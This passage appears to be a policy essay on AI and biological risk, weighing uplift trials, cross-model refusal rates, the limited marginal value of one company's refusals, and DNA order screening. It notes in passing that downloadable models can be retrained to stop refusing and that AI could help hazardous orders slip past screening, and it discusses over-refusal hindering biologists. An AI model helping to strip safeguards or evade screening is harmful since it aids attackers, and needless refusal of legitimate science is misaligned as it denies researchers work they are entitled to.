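The laboratory estimate of 1.4 gives an r of about 30%. The plausible range is 0% to 62%, so r is highly uncertain even before considering other models.

A gain in the laboratory also does not necessarily increase outbreaks proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold gain. On that estimate, removing a fivefold gain would prevent 80% of laboratory successes but only half of the outbreaks. These are opinions about a hypothetical result, though the forecasts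 moved closer together after respondents saw the actual trial and each other's estimates.

### Stronger models and more skilled users

Today's models are far more capable than those in either study. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. Later findings depend heavily on who is using the model.

Novices still seem to have trouble putting a model's knowledge into practice. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people without scientific training had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a known pandemic virus. Half used an early version of Beam, the company's first downloadable model, and half used another downloadable model. An expert scored the plans, and the median score was zero in both groups. Only three people scored above zero, and one of them earned most of the points. Yet all 13 downloadable models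 the company compared scored between 48% and 61% on a written test about human pathogens, where the expert reference score was 31%.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model materially helps novices, but the trial can't quite establish that. Five hours is very short, and every group had a model, so the trial couldn't measure whether the models helped more than the internet alone. One participant scored 56 points, which is a reason to test more people, since an attack would need only one success. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

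People with scientific training seem to benefit more. Chan and colleagues point out that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. In the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic describes an exercise that tested this on a beneficial task, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three general biologists and three specialists in plant disease each worked with an expert in using language models. Two of the general biologists' teams outperformed all three of the plant disease specialists' teams. The teams finished their plans in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

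Only six teams took part, none worked without a model, and their plans were not carried out. In a separate exercise on catastrophic scenarios, non-expert teams reported moderate to high gains at most stages, but all five plans had critical gaps when reviewed. Anthropic judged that the model was weak at recovering from serious errors but could probably improve an expert team's chances of success.

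If this pattern holds, refusing to help skilled teams prevents more harm than refusing to help novices. But a skilled team's questions can look like ordinary research, so the refusals best justified on safety grounds may also hinder professional biologists most.

Refusals also can't prevent misuse of a stolen model. Anthropic thought a well-resourced state that tried hard would have a significant chance of getting access to the model without its safeguards.

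### When another model will answer

The third condition is that nobody else supplies the answer. Of the 398 restricted prompts in BioTIER, 388 (97.5%) got an answer from at least one of its 52 models. The most permissive model alone answered 95.2%, so an attacker would not need to try many models.

However, when Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models that companies run as services, the four together answered only about 60% of the restricted prompts. The strictest model added nothing to that total, because every prompt it answered was also answered by at least one of the others.

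The value of the strictest company's refusals therefore depends on which models are good enough for an attacker. If any of the 52 models is good enough, the refusals withhold at most ten answers that the attacker couldn't get elsewhere. If only the four leading models are, about 40% of the refused answers are unavailable elsewhere. Refusing the other 60% helps only if the company's answers would have been better than its competitors'.

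Suppose a team has a 1% chance of success without AI, 3% with a permissive model, and 4% with the strictest company's model if it answered freely. If the permissive model didn't exist, refusing would reduce the team's chance from 4% to 1% and prevent three-quarters of the expected harm. Because the team can use the permissive model instead, refusing reduces the chance only to 3% and prevents a quarter of the harm. Under the decision rule, the company should therefore tolerate roughly three times the probability of misuse before it blocks a request. If the permissive model became as good as the company's, refusing would prevent none of the expected harm and r would fall to zero.

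Defenders of strict safeguards reply that models differ in capability. SPIKE-Bench supports this reply, because some models complied with every request but produced almost nothing that passed the later stages. But all 13 downloadable models exceeded the expert reference score on the pathogen test, which weakens it. The reply is probably strongest for difficult research and weakest for established knowledge, which a slightly older model can often explain just as well.

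Even a real difference in capability may not last. Marshall and colleagues cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that downloadable models were about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026. A company's strict refusals may therefore delay access to a capability more than they prevent it. A delay still helps if governments and laboratories use the time to improve their defences, but it helps less than permanent protection would, and the filter hinders scientists for as long as it stays in place.

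The other reply is that the common standard Marshall and colleagues propose could close the gap, although they acknowledge that uniform safeguards could have the same blind spots. Mistaken refusals would also do more harm to science under a common standard, because a biologist wrongly refused by one service can now try another, but a shared mistake would block the question everywhere. That is a reason to limit the standard to material with little legitimate use.

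Refusals are hardest to enforce in downloadable models, because people who download a model can retrain it to stop refusing. Such a model can still be fairly strict without losing much usefulness to general users. Beam, a downloadable model, refused 64.6% of BioTIER's restricted prompts and answered 97.2% of the benign ones.

Reflection AI judged Beam's release acceptable partly because it added little to the risk that comparable downloadable models already posed. This is a reasonable way to assess one release, but it can let the total risk grow over many. If each of ten successive models raised the risk by 7% over the one before, every release might look harmless, yet the risk would nearly double.

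### The case that the evidence is thin

Some researchers doubt that the risk was ever large enough to justify these measures. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the public evidence and found it too speculative and methodologically weak to support popular fears. They examined four early studies of whether language models help people plan a biological attack:

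| Study | Participants | Compared with the internet? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, 2023 | 9–12 | No | Possible gain |
| RAND | 45 | Yes | No significant gain |
| OpenAI | 100 | Yes | No significant gain |
| Anthropic | Not stated | Yes | Minor gain, significance unclear |

The four were not fully independent, because the same contractor took part in three of them. Peppin and colleagues also argue that getting information is only an early step. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and then has to produce and release the agent. By some estimates, only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. Peppin and colleagues therefore recommend studying the whole process, and focusing on models built for biology rather than on all general-purpose models.

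Several of the reviewers worked for AI companies, including Cohere and Mistral, which have an interest in lighter rules. But their criticisms of the early studies are sound, and readers can check them against the published results. Their argument is weaker when they infer a lack of immediate risk from the absence of significant gains, because small studies often miss real effects.

The sceptics' claim that language models offer little more than the internet no longer holds for knowledge, because novices improved so much in the computer-based study. Their argument about the other steps in the chain has held up better, since novices gained little in the laboratory and no team in Anthropic's exercise on catastrophic scenarios produced a plan without critical gaps.

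The case for concentrating on specialised models is weaker now that Fable 5's underlying model has outperformed specialised protein models on a gene-therapy task. The estimate of 30,000 capable people also supports the sceptics less than it seems to. If skill and equipment are the main barriers, better information could help those people most. Almost all of the early research studied how an attack is planned, not laboratory work. The largest public laboratory trial tested only novices, with models more than a year old. A trial with trained biologists and current models would do much more to settle the dispute, provided it used a harmless stand-in, as the earlier trial did.

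### Screening DNA orders

If the other steps needed to cause harm matter so much, some safeguards can go there. Many projects require custom DNA, and the firms that make it can check whether an order contains a hazardous sequence and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Unlike a refusal, this screening doesn't limit what virologists or other users can ask an AI, and it affects only people who order DNA.

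Screening also applies equally to attackers who used a stolen model, a retrained downloadable one or no AI at all. Its protection therefore doesn't depend on AI companies agreeing on a standard, but DNA suppliers do need to agree on one, because an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

Screening DNA orders can't replace every safeguard on a model, because some threats don't involve ordering DNA. AI can also make screening less effective. Quan and colleagues cite 2025 work that found screening needed strengthening to catch sequences that AI had redesigned. Anthropic and Reflection AI now test whether their models could help someone get a hazardous order past a screening system.

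Refusing that kind of help hinders legitimate work less than most other restrictions do, because such work rarely needs it. The refusal would also protect a barrier to attackers who use other companies' models.
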